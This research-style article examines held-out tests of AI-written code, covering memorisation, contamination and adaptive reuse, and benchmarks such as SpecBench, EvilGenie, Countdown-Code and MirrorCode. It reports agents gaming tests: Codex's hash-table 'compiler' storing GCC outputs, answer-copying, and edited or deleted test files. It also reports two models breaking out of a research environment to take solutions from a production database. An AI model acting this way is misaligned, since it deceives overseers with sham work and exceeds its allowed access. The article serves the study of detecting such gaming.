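# Held-Out Tests of AI-Produced Work: What They Show About Capability and How Memorisation Defeats Them

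## What held-out tests are meant to show, and how a memoriser passes them

A held-out test is one that an evaluator keeps from the producer of a piece of work and uses to score the finished work. The producer may be a person or an AI system, and the work may be a program, a research method or a trained model. Most producers also have visible tests, whose content or score they can use while working. Visible tests are useful because a failing test shows a programmer where to look. But a producer can pass a visible test either by acquiring the ability the evaluator meant to measure or by fitting the work to the test, and the score looks the same either way. Evaluators use held-out tests to try to tell which happened.

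*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) defines a capability as a claim about a model's performance across all the tasks in some family. Its simplest example is addition, where the family contains every pair of whole numbers. A test score covers only the pairs tested, so the capability has to be inferred from it. That inference depends on how the evaluator chose the pairs and what the producer knew about them.

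Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy for the reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) adapts this to single attempts, defining a hack as an attempt that earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. This definition can be applied exactly because the paper's task, a small arithmetic problem built for the purpose, has a true reward that takes little computation. For most real work the true reward is not available, and the held-out test is used in its place.

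That substitution gives the held-out gap, which is the visible-test score minus the held-out score. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, treat a positive gap as a measure of reward hacking. They assume that the held-out tests require nothing beyond the written specification, so a genuine solution should pass both sets. Khalifa and colleagues are more careful and do not count passing the visible tests but failing the held-out ones as hacking without further evidence, because the program may contain an ordinary mistake.

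A memorising gamer, or memoriser for short, is a system that scores well by storing or recognising test items, without the general ability that the test is meant to measure. The name implies no intent on the system's part. In *Background* (2025), which discusses cheating in AI evaluations, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) likewise says that the violation of the evaluator's intent is what matters for measurement, regardless of what the model understood.

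### Four kinds of held-out test

Held-out tests vary in how similar they are to what the producer saw. All of them can be illustrated with a small programming task, which is to return the number of days in February for a given year.

The held-out test closest to the visible one uses unseen inputs, which are further years that the evaluator holds back from the same source. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) gives the standard definition of a holdout dataset as one that comes from the same distribution as the dataset it is compared with and stays hidden throughout development. A pass is evidence that the visible score did not depend on the particular items in the visible set. It doesn't show that the items resemble anything a user would want, because if the visible years were an unusual selection, the held-out years are unusual in the same way.

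Behavioural equivalence is a wider requirement, under which two programs must give the same output for every input. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* gives notation for a closely related idea. It treats a program as a function F from inputs to outputs and its specification as another function S, and the program succeeds on input i when F(i) = S(i). In a test of equivalence, an existing program takes the place of S. The evaluator can then run both programs on as many inputs as time allows, including awkward ones such as a negative year or a word typed where a number should be. No one can test every input, so a pass supports the claim that the new program could replace the old one on inputs like those in the sample. It doesn't show that the old program was correct. If the existing calendar program wrongly gives 1900 a leap day, an equivalent program has to do the same.

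A probe family is a set of test tasks generated by one rule or built around one idea, and it is hidden when the producer has seen no member of it. Century years that are not leap years, such as 1700, 1800, 1900 and 2100, form one such family. A producer who has seen only ordinary years has no stored example to copy. Passing is therefore stronger evidence that the work can handle a kind of case its producer never met, though only for the families the evaluator thought to include. According to Wu and colleagues, when m families have nothing in common, the number of tests needed to estimate the failure rate in every one of them to within ε grows at least in proportion to m/ε². Ten unrelated families need about ten times as many tests as one, and adding a thousand tests from a familiar family does not improve the estimates for the other nine.

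Adjacent-task transfer is the test furthest from the original task. The evaluator applies a method developed on one task to a related task, dataset or model and checks whether the gain persists. In the calendar case, the evaluator would test the procedure that produced the February program, perhaps by applying it to the date of Easter. A pass supports the claim that the method is useful beyond the task it was tuned on. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, distinguish reusing a training procedure from reusing a trained model. Their example is DreamerV3, a learning system that used one training configuration on more than 150 tasks but learned a separate model for each. They also note that success on held-out levels of a game does not by itself establish that a player can transfer to another game.

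### The February example, worked through

The visible years are 2000, 2019, 2020 and 2023, and the correct answers are 29, 28, 29 and 28 days in February. The held-out years are 1900, 2024 and 2100. A Gregorian year is a leap year if it is divisible by four, except that century years must also be divisible by 400, so the held-out answers are 28, 29 and 28.

One program is a lookup table that stores the four visible answers and returns 28 for any other year. It passes all four visible tests and two of the three held-out tests, getting 1900 and 2100 right and 2024 wrong. Another program returns 29 if the year is divisible by four and 28 otherwise. Its author tried to solve the problem but did not know about the exception for century years, understandably, because the only century year in the visible tests, 2000, follows the simple rule. This program also passes all four visible tests, but it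 returns 29 for all three held-out years and is right only for 2024.

The memoriser therefore passes two of the three held-out tests, while the honest program passes one. The held-out gap is 33 percentage points for the memoriser and 67 for the honest program, so anyone who read the gap as a measure of gaming would wrongly suspect the honest program. Failing held-out tests does not prove gaming. Passing them does not prove ability either, because with one more entry in its table, 29 for 2024, the memoriser would pass all three while still containing no rule.

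The trouble is that the ranking depends on which years are chosen. Two of the three belong to the hidden family of non-leap century years, where a default answer of 28 happens to be correct.

| Program | 1900, 2024, 2100 | 2024, 2028, 2032 | 2021, 2022, 2025 | Every year from 1900 to 2299 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, otherwise 28 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 305 of 400 |
| Divisible by four | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 397 of 400 |
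| Full Gregorian rule | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 400 of 400 |

Over the full 400 years, the partial rule is far more accurate than the table. The evaluator had a good reason to pick 1900, 2024 and 2100, because those years distinguish the full rule from anything less, but they are a bad choice for distinguishing a partial rule from a table.

### What a clean run is worth

Picking probes by hand makes this sort of accident more likely, so evaluators usually draw them at random. Suppose a program is correct on a share p of all inputs, and the evaluator draws n inputs independently. The program passes all of them with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.95 and n = 30 this is about 0.21, so a program that is wrong on one input in twenty still passes all thirty tests about one time in five.

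For years drawn at random from the 400 in the table above, the lookup table has p = 0.7625. It passes ten draws about 7% of the time and thirty draws about three times in ten thousand. The divisible-by-four rule has p = 0.9925 and passes thirty draws about 80% of the time. Random testing therefore exposes the memoriser quickly but will usually miss the rule's rare errors.

The same formula also gives a bound on the failure rate when every test passes. If the failure rate is q, the probability of passing all n tests is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, all n tests would pass less than one time in twenty. This is what it means to say that no failures in n tests bounds the failure rate at 3/n with 95% confidence. Exposing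 the divisible-by-four rule with that confidence takes about 400 random draws.

Engineers and doctors both use the rule. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reproduces figures from IEC 61508-7, part of an international standard on the safety of electronic systems. By these figures, showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 takes 300 demands without a failure at 95% confidence, and 460 at 99%. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30 and warns against concluding that a drug is harmless because a trial detected no harm. The approximation is inaccurate for very small samples. By the exact calculation, a perfect score on three tests rules out only failure rates above 63% at 95% confidence.

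In *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, Hamlet (1985) works out a similar case, in which 45 tests without a failure give 90% confidence that a program is right at least 95% of the time. He objects that the number does not depend on the size of the program or of its input domain, and it seems to him much too low. He is also uneasy about the conditions under which the calculation holds.

One condition is that the evaluator draws inputs as they occur in real use. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, say the number of tests for each class of input should be proportional to how often that class comes up. Hamlet points out that uniformly random numbers look nothing like a radar signal or a payroll file, so a program could pass any number of tests on them and still fail on the first real input. Among the February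 programs, the divisible-by-four rule never makes a mistake if users only ask about years between 1901 and 2099, so its score of one out of three understates how reliable it is for them.

Even when the test inputs match real use, a clean run supports a claim about average accuracy. Wu and colleagues stress that this claim needs no assumption about how the program works inside, so it holds for lookup tables as well as for rules. It is much harder to support a claim that the program is right on every input, or wrong on at most a few. Suppose there are about a million possible inputs (all strings of 20 bits) and a program fails on one block of 101 consecutive inputs at an unknown place. An evaluator who runs 2,500 tests will miss the block at least three times in four and see the same results as for a perfect program. Wu and colleagues turn this argument into a proof that black-box testing cannot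 in general certify rule-like correctness. Testing can establish more if the evaluator knows what kind of program it is. If it is known to compute a parity function, which reports whether some fixed set of bits contains an odd number of ones, then any wrong program errs on exactly half of all inputs, and ten random tests miss it about once in a thousand. The evaluator can't reason this way about a program that may be a memoriser, because any entry in a table can be wrong independently of the others.

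The other condition is that no information about the held-out inputs reaches the producer. The formula pⁿ holds only if the program does not depend on which inputs are drawn. A program that stores the answers to 300 held-out questions and returns nonsense for everything else passes all 300. The 3/n rule then puts its failure rate below 1%, although its true failure rate is close to 100%. Hamlet saw this danger in the ordinary testing of his day and suggested imagining the programmer as an antagonist who knew the testing methods in advance and could adjust an incorrect program until it passed.

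### Four routes to the hidden test

An evaluator can break the second condition without showing anybody the test. A memoriser can arrive prepared by any of four routes.

A memoriser can store visible items that resemble the hidden ones. If the held-out list repeats a visible item, such as 2020, or asks the same question in other words, a stored answer will do. The hidden item is formally secret, but the producer has already seen the same item or a close match. This works best against tests on unseen inputs, because those inputs come from the same source as the visible items and are likely to include near-duplicates.

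A memoriser can pass a held-out test by obtaining the answers. Contamination means that test items or their answers reach the system before scoring. In a 2025 review of its own evaluations, CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, distinguishes two forms. In training-data contamination, the items were in the text from which the model learned. In solution contamination, the system finds the answer during the evaluation, for instance on the internet or in a file left in the working environment. A test written after a model's release is safe from training-data contamination but may still be open to solution contamination. Using questions from a hidden family does not protect against either form if the answers leak.

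A memoriser can guess the family of cases that the hidden tests come from. This is easiest on an enumerable axis, a property of the test with so few likely values that a solver can prepare for each one. For example, if a program has to process blocks of data that usually come in five sizes, keeping one size secret hides very little. The program can carry a separate routine for each of the five and handle every other size badly. This is called fingerprinting, because the work behaves differently depending on which test setting it recognises. According to *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), a probe on such an axis "measures knowledge coverage, not generalization". The extra entry for 2024 in the February table is the same kind of guess, since 2024 is the next leap year after those on the visible list.

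Finally, a memoriser can learn from repeated scores through adaptive reuse, which means scoring successive attempts on the same held-out data and using each score to guide the next attempt. Suppose the producer of the lookup table never sees the held-out years but receives a total after every submission. The table scores two out of three. The producer changes the entry for 2024 to 29, submits again, and the total rises to three. If it had not risen, the producer could have tried changing 2028 next. A producer who can see the questions but not the answers can recover the whole key to a hundred two-choice questions in about a hundred submissions, by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the total rises or falls. Tests on adjacent tasks have the same weakness when a developer tries many methods on the "new" task and reports the one that transferred best.

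## SpecBench and EvilGenie: hidden tests for code written by agents

A coding agent is a language model that can open files, run commands and revise a program over many steps without a person directing each step. Agents can write more code than their users can review, so users tend to rely on whether the tests pass. In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI released SpecBench, a set of tasks for measuring how much good test results overstate a program's quality.

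### What the agent sees in SpecBench

SpecBench has 30 tasks, each of which is to write a complete piece of systems software. The smallest is a parser for JSON, a common text format for data, and the researchers' own version is about 1,500 lines long. The largest is an operating system kernel, at about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent receives a written specification, starter code with the functions left empty, and an average of 59 visible tests. It writes code, runs the visible tests and revises. The researchers then run a held-out set, averaging 93 tests, that the agent has never seen. Their own version of each program passes both sets, so every task can be solved.

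Each visible test checks one feature, and the held-out tests combine those features. The paper's main example is a database that answers SQL queries. The visible tests separately check SELECT, which picks out columns from a table; JOIN, which matches the rows of two tables; GROUP BY, which sorts rows into groups for counting or averaging; and HAVING, which keeps only the groups that meet a condition. A held-out test might join a list of employees to a list of departments, group the result by department, and keep only the departments with more than ten people. These combinations are a probe family in the sense used above, though not a completely hidden one, because the agent can read in the specification that users will combine features.

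The score is the held-out gap, which the paper writes as

Δ = s_val − s_test,

where s_val and s_test are the shares of the visible and held-out tests that the program passes. A database that passes every visible test and 35% of the held-out ones has Δ = 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, or 65 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues, who treat a positive gap as a measure of reward hacking, take a Δ of zero as a sign that there was none.

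### Gaps by size, model and search

The researchers made about 2,000 runs with three agents. Codex used OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode used several models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. The paper compares three outer search programs, which decide which draft an agent should work on next. Linear revises a single draft repeatedly and submits the last version. Autoresearch does the same but submits the version with the best visible score. AIDE, which some of the same researchers developed, keeps a branching tree of drafts and expands the most promising one by visible score.

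Most combinations of agent and search program ended with visible scores close to 100%, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points between the two scores under all three search programs. Codex did best on the held-out tests with AIDE and had its largest gap with Autoresearch, whereas OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. No search program was best for every agent, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the choice of search program matters less than the model.

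According to the paper's abstract, the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body of the paper gives 27 points and applies the figure to the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds. So the steep growth is in the worst runs, although the average gap also rises with size. At 27 points per tenfold increase, the 90th percentile would rise by about 50 points between the JSON parser and the operating-system kernel. No task under 10,000 lines had a gap above 21 points, while the largest gap among tasks above 25,000 lines was 100 points. Size is still a poor predictor for any single run, since it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some short programs have features that interact in difficult ways, and some long ones divide neatly into parts.

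Zhao and colleagues also find that the gap is smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, though it does not reach zero even for the strongest models.

Giving the agents longer to search did not reliably close these gaps. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout. For Codex and Claude Code it began small and then grew in the later steps, and the worst tenth of runs often got worse as the search went on. The researchers' explanation is that an agent trying to pass a failing visible test adds a fix for that one feature and leaves the overall design as it was.

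An earlier study by the same team, reprinted as an appendix to the SpecBench paper, includes ten optimisation problems such as scheduling and packing. Agents could see their score on a few instances of each problem, and the researchers then scored the result on the full set. In 46.8% of cases the visible score improved and the full score did not, and the researchers count all of these as reward hacking. That seems too broad, because a search that tries a hundred versions and keeps the one with the best visible score will sometimes keep one that did well on those few instances by chance, even if every edit was an honest attempt. When the researchers prompted the model to check its own work for hacking whenever the visible score improved, the hacking rate on these problems rose from 44.1% to 64.8%.

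### A compiler made of stored answers

One program in SpecBench, which Codex wrote for the C compiler task, is a clear case of gaming. A compiler translates code that people write, in this case in C, into instructions that a processor can run. The visible tests supply short C programs, and the agent's compiler passes if the translated programs print the right output.

Codex first compiled all these C programs with GCC, an established compiler already on the machine, ran them and recorded what they printed. It then computed a hash of each program's text, which is a short code that is always the same for the same text. Codex stored the hashes and outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. When its "compiler" receives a C program, it computes the hash, looks up the output in the table and produces instructions that print it, without analysing the C code.

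The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues report that the same AIDE run had earlier produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE ranks drafts by visible score, so it chose the table, as a developer who saw only those scores would have done.

This case fits even a strict definition of reward hacking. As the visible score rose from 53% to 97%, the held-out score fell from 43% to zero, so pursuing the measure made the work worse. But the case is little evidence for the value of combining features in hidden tests, as SpecBench does, because any C program outside the table would have exposed the trick, even one that used a single feature.

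### Whether a gap shows gaming or weakness

Zhao and colleagues read a selection of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. A far more common cause of the gaps was what they call feature isolation. In the SQL task, agents tended to write a separate routine for each command. Each routine worked by itself, but the routines kept no common record of which columns existed, so GROUP BY could not find a column that a JOIN had brought in. The database in the example above, with its 65-point gap, failed in this way, and the researchers say that the agent was not deliberately hacking.

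An honest programmer of limited skill could get the same score. Suppose that every feature of a program works perfectly in isolation, but any two features have a 5% chance of interfering when a query uses both. A query with four features contains six pairs. If the pairs are independent, the query works with probability 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. The program then scores 100% on the visible tests and 74% on the held-out tests, a gap of 26 points without any gaming. For a weaker programmer, whose features interfere 10% of the time, the held-out score is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, and the gap is 47 points.

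This simple model predicts both of SpecBench's main trends. Weaker programmers leave more interference between features, and larger programs have more features that can interfere. Zhao and colleagues explain why gaps grow with size in much the same way, saying that the connections inside a program multiply faster than its features. But if lack of skill predicts the trends as well as gaming does, the trends aren't evidence that the gap measures gaming.

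SpecBench replies that the specification already requires every combination in the held-out tests. This is a good answer to the charge that the tests are unfair, because a database that cannot group by a joined column is defective. But it doesn't explain why the program failed. The agent may have written code only to pass the visible tests, or it may have found the combination hard to implement.

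Even the claim about combinations is not quite right for the C compiler task. Of its 299 held-out tests, 61 contain invalid C programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that declares the same variable twice. According to the paper, the visible tests cover ordinary features such as arithmetic, pointers and control flow. Rejecting invalid programs is already part of the C language, but it is not a combination of those features. An agent whose compiler handled every valid program correctly but never rejected an invalid one would have a gap of about 20 points.

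Something similar happened with Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers tested it against the GCC torture suite, a collection of more than 900 C programs, rather than SpecBench. Zhao and colleagues later ran the compiler on SpecBench, where it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. The 14.5-point gap corresponds to about 50 failed tests, almost all of them among the 61 invalid programs, a kind of test the torture suite does not contain.

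The gap reflects only a difference in content between the two sets of tests, because nobody had tuned the compiler to SpecBench's 46 visible tests any more than to the held-out ones. This makes it hard to agree with SpecBench that the gap is evidence of reward hacking when people supervise the work. Also, 150 of the 299 held-out tests were not held out for this compiler, because they came from the torture suite, which its developers had used all along. If it passes all 150, as its reported record on the torture suite implies, its score on the other 149 is about 66%.

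| Program for the C compiler task | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's 7,900-line compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |
| Codex's table of stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

Ranking by the gap alone would put the 7,900-line compiler above Claude's C Compiler, which is a much better program. Programs that did not work at all had a gap of zero on this task, the best possible result. The gap is therefore of little use without the held-out score.

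One of SpecBench's experiments bears on the cause of the gap. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the held-out tests unchanged. If the agents could combine features but had neglected to, the gap should shrink. In the SQL task it fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could write a better database when the visible tests required it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement amounts to about three of them. The new visible tests may also have been so similar to the held-out ones that an agent could pass both by fitting the visible ones. In the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and in several other tasks it hardly moved. The researchers say these tasks did not improve because the combinations are difficult to get right. If so, part of what they measure as reward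 hacking is lack of skill.

### EvilGenie: comparing held-out tests with a reader's verdict

Someone usually has to read a program to find out why it failed a hidden test, and that is more practical with short programs than with compilers. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) used problems from programming contests to test how well automatic methods detect reward hacking, with human review as the standard. They published a first version in November 2025 and a revised one in May 2026.

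EvilGenie used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a public collection of contest problems. For each one, the agent worked for up to ten minutes in a folder containing the problem statement, a template for the solution, a file of test inputs with the correct answers, and a script that ran the tests. The agent could read and change all four files, so it could cheat by copying answers into its program, having the program read them from the file, or altering the script. The researchers had removed a random 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten, without telling the agents. These held-out tests are unseen inputs from the same source as the visible ones, so they are closer to the visible tests than SpecBench's combinations are.

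EvilGenie compares three ways to detect hacks. The first, held-out tests, flags any program that passes every visible test but fails at least one hidden test. The second is a judge, another language model that reads the problem and the finished program and classifies the program as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. The third flags any change to the test files. Gabor and colleagues reviewed 27 programs by hand. These were the flagged programs and some that the judge had called heuristics.

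A heuristic here is a program that uses a rule of thumb that works for many inputs but does not solve the problem. One of Claude's programs searched exhaustively for the answer when the input was small and returned 0 when it was large, much as the lookup table in the February example returned 28 for any year it did not contain. The researchers do not count heuristics as reward hacking, but they consider them undesirable because they look like solutions.

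The main comparison covered three agents, all running models from 2025: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nine of the problems had faulty tests. On the other 145, the agents made 435 submissions, and 276 of these passed every visible test. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Verdict on programs that passed all visible tests | Also passed all held-out tests | Failed a held-out test |
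|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 258 | 4 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 |
| Reward hack | 1 | 2 |
| Correct, but the agent deleted the test files | 5 | 0 |

The held-out tests flagged nine programs, four of them wrongly. Including the nine faulty problems brings the total to 14, of which seven were hacks, three were heuristics and four were honest mistakes. Three of the honest programs used an algorithm that was too slow, and one overlooked an unusual case. Each of the four failed only one held-out test. The numbers are small, but they bear directly on the dispute over SpecBench, because here people read the programs and found that almost three in ten of those with a gap had not gamed the tests.

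The held-out tests also missed three of Claude's heuristics, which passed every visible and hidden test because the tests for that problem covered the possible inputs poorly. Each problem also had at most ten hidden tests. By the calculation in the previous section, passing all ten rules out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. In the one hack that passed every test, Gemini had altered the test script, but its solution was correct, so the tests had not missed a faulty solution.

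Comparing visible and hidden scores cannot detect some other hacks, although a person reading the code spots them at once. In two of the three cases where Claude copied answers into its program on a sound problem, it copied only a few of them and failed the visible tests as well.

The judge did better. Gabor and colleagues tested several models as the judge on the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code. On the sound problems, GPT-5 missed no known hacks and raised one false alarm, over a legitimate program that contained an adjustable parameter. GPT-4.1 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors, while the much older GPT-3.5 missed four hacks. For the same two agents, the held-out tests raised three false alarms. Adding the tests to the judge improved detection only slightly, and the researchers used the judge without the tests in later experiments with newer models. They still recommend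 held-out tests as a first filter in large studies because a judge costs more to run.

These results probably overstate the judge's accuracy. The researchers could not read every program, so they spot-checked some and assumed that the rest were legitimate unless a detector had flagged them. If all the judges missed a hack, the researchers would most likely have recorded it as legitimate. The claim that GPT-5 missed nothing therefore means that it missed no hack that the other detectors or the spot checks found.

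The nine faulty problems show what agents do when an honest solution cannot pass. In most of them, the tests accept only one of several correct answers, a defect that also affects better-known benchmarks. One problem asks for any pair of numbers with a certain property. For the input 1, infinitely many pairs would be correct if the problem set no upper limit on their size, but the test accepts only 20250126 and 1. Codex copied answers into its program on four of these nine problems, Claude on three and Gemini on two. On the 145 sound problems, Codex did so on one, Claude on three and Gemini on none. Here the held-out tests missed three hacks that passed every test. GPT-5, acting as judge, wrongly flagged two solutions as hacks and missed two actual hacks. Both misses were on a problem with an incorrect test, which the judge could not have known about because it saw the program but not the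 tests.

It is also unclear whether a judge would do as well on longer programs. Gabor and colleagues note that their judge wrongly flagged about 1% of submissions overall, while METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had a rate of 4.6% in a study with more complex tasks. They add that other researchers found judges much less accurate on changes to large code bases than on contest problems. SpecBench's programs are longer still, and held-out tests may be more useful there because the code is harder to read.

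Shetty and Jain (2025) used GPT-5 to look for reward hacks in solutions to GSO, a benchmark in which models try to make existing software run faster. They had GPT-5 judge each solution several times and took the majority verdict. The judge flagged about 30% of solutions as reward hacks, and the benchmark's correctness tests caught many of these but not all. They tuned the judge by checking hundreds of its accusations by hand, which would reduce false accusations but could not show how many hacks it had missed.

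The measured rate of reward hacking depends as much on what counts as a hack as on the choice of detector. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 classed 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's submissions as reward hacks, but the rate rises to 25.3% if heuristics are included. About 4% of submissions passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. A third of those were honest mistakes, and some of the hacks were not among them, so the closeness of 4% to 4.5% does not mean that the two methods flagged the same submissions.

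### Counting only confirmed hacks

In March 2026, Khalifa and colleagues designed their measure to avoid this confusion. Their own arithmetic task, Countdown-Code, allows an exact check, but they also wanted to know whether models that had learned to cheat on it would cheat on ordinary programming problems. They tested this on two existing collections, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset, showing the model up to three tests for each problem and hiding the rest.

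They do not accept a failed hidden test as sufficient evidence of hacking, so they also look for evidence in the code. A small language model, GPT-5-nano, monitors for hacks using the visible tests, the hidden tests and the program. It reports a hack only if the program contains values copied from the visible tests or returns a fixed answer that suits those tests but would not work in general.

In one example, a program should calculate a certain sum from any list of numbers. The visible tests gave two lists, with the answers 6 and 14. The model's program is a lookup table that returns 6 for the first list, 14 for the second and 0 for every other list, and the monitor can detect this from the code. Another program should calculate how long a series of effects lasts in total when some of them overlap. It goes through the list in a sensible way but handles overlaps wrongly. If two effects of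 length 2 start at times 1 and 2, they cover 3 units of time, but the program returns 2. None of the visible tests contained an overlap that would have revealed the error, so it passed them too. The same trained model, a version of Qwen3-8B, wrote both programs. Both count towards a held-out gap, but only the lookup table counts under the stricter criterion.

The rate is the number of confirmed hacks divided by the number of programs that pass the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues leave out programs that fail the visible tests because those have earned no reward. If the failures were in the denominator, a model too weak to pass anything would have a hacking rate of zero, the same as a model that never tries to hack. SpecBench's gap has the same fault with programs that do not work. Because the rate counts only successful hacks, it misses clumsy ones like Claude's, which fail the visible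 tests.

On HumanEval, the rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 4% before any training on Countdown-Code to 41% afterwards. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 3% to 38%. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after training on another model's solutions, a few of which contained hacks, and 17% after reinforcement learning. On the harder LeetCodeDataset, the rates after training were between 10% and 14%. These are small models, and the researchers deliberately placed them in a setting that rewarded cheating, so the figures are weak evidence of how often commercial agents hack. However, they show that the stricter criterion can reveal large differences between models without relying on a gap.

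The criterion depends on how accurately the monitor labels programs. The researchers compared its labels with human labels for eight versions of the models. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. In the worst cases the monitor and the human gave different labels to one program in four, so a small difference between two hacking rates could easily come from the monitor's errors.

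Some researchers look for cheating without judging the finished program. ImpossibleBench, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, alters tests so that they contradict the problem statement. A program that follows the statement must then fail, so any pass counts as a hack. Gabor and colleagues object that some of the passes come from agents correcting a wrong test, which a user might welcome even though the instructions forbade it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants shortcuts in the environment, and a program can detect with certainty when an agent uses them. This removes the need to infer cheating from a score, but only for the planted shortcuts. A monitor of this kind would have missed Codex's table of stored answers unless the designers had thought to include that shortcut.

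## MirrorCode: matching the output of an existing program

SpecBench leaves room to argue about what its written specifications require. MirrorCode avoids most of that argument by using an existing piece of real software as the specification. An agent has to write a new program whose output matches the original's, and anyone unsure of the correct output can run the original to check. The research organisation Epoch AI developed the benchmark with METR, which also funded it. Rein (2026), in *MirrorCode*, announced preliminary results for METR in April 2026, and Epoch AI released the full benchmark in June.

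### A task from start to finish

MirrorCode's 25 targets are command-line programs that print text. According to Epoch AI's main *MirrorCode* page, they include Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, cryptography software and interpreters for programming languages.

For each task, Epoch gives the agent execute-only access to the original program, meaning the agent can run it but not read its code. The agent can try any command and see the output. It also has the documentation and a set of visible tests. Because it has no source code or internet connection, it cannot translate the original program piece by piece and has to devise its own structure.

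The agent writes its version in a programming language that Epoch has chosen. While working, it can use a tool to score its code on the visible tests without ending the session. When it submits, Epoch copies the code into a separate, isolated environment and runs hundreds or thousands of tests there. On average, 34% of the tests are held out. The new program passes a test only if its ordinary output and error messages exactly match the original's, and Epoch counts a task as solved only if the program passes every test.

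Epoch AI explains that these arrangements block several ways of cheating. An agent can't pass by submitting code that forwards each command to the original program and prints the result, because the original is absent from the scoring sandbox. It would also gain nothing by tampering with the scoring tool in its own sandbox, because the final scoring happens elsewhere.

The ban on internet access also appears to matter. In an experiment with a similar benchmark from Meta, *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave agents internet access but told them not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges flagged cheating on 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% for Gemini 3 Flash, mostly because the agents had looked up the original source code. These rates are rough, since the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of these models' tasks. Yang and colleagues concluded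 that blocking access was safer than detecting cheating afterwards.

Epoch also ran a red-team check, in which it told the agent to get a high score by bypassing the normal evaluation. No agent managed to cheat on the current version of the set-up. This is better evidence than a lack of cheating in ordinary runs, where the agents may not have tried. But it covers only the models Epoch tested, and stronger ones may succeed. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of the company's research environment during a security evaluation and took the solutions from the production database of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced both models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks, and one was an unreleased model more capable than those on the market.

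### What the held-out tests do to a lookup table

A table of the visible answers, like the one Codex wrote for SpecBench's C compiler, would pass about 66% of MirrorCode's tests on average and fail nearly all the rest. For a target with 2,001 tests and the average share held out, it would pass about 1,320, too few to count as a solution.

However, the agent can get the right answer to any hidden test by running the original program on that input. Epoch keeps secret only which inputs it will use. An agent could therefore memorise many more answers than the visible tests provide. Suppose the target is a calendar program that prints one month at a time, for any year from 1 to 9999. The agent could run the original for all 119,988 possible months and store the answers in a table. No hidden test of a valid month could expose the table, because its output would always match the original's. The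 table would serve users about as well as the original, apart from its size, but the agent would not have shown that it could work out a calendar.

Storing answers fails for programs that read files. One of MirrorCode's targets, gotree, works with evolutionary trees, which show how species descend from common ancestors. If every branching point splits in two, there are 34,459,425 ways to arrange just ten species in such a tree, before counting different names, branch lengths or the program's commands. An agent can't store enough answers to cover even small files, so it has to write code that processes trees.

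The held-out tests give less protection when people quote partial scores. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task* reports that models typically pass 90% or more of the tests even when they fail to solve a target. With the average split of 66% visible and 34% hidden tests, a program could score about 90% (0.66 + 0.34 × 0.70) by passing every visible test and only 70% of the hidden ones, a gap of 30 points.

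### Results, and what counts as solved

*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate in the June release, at 56%. The Decoder gives 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Epoch estimates that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and solved only simpler programs. At least one run passed every test for 17 of the 25 targets, and the best run passed over 99% of the tests for four more. The agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also had particular trouble with a mathematics package and an email authentication library.

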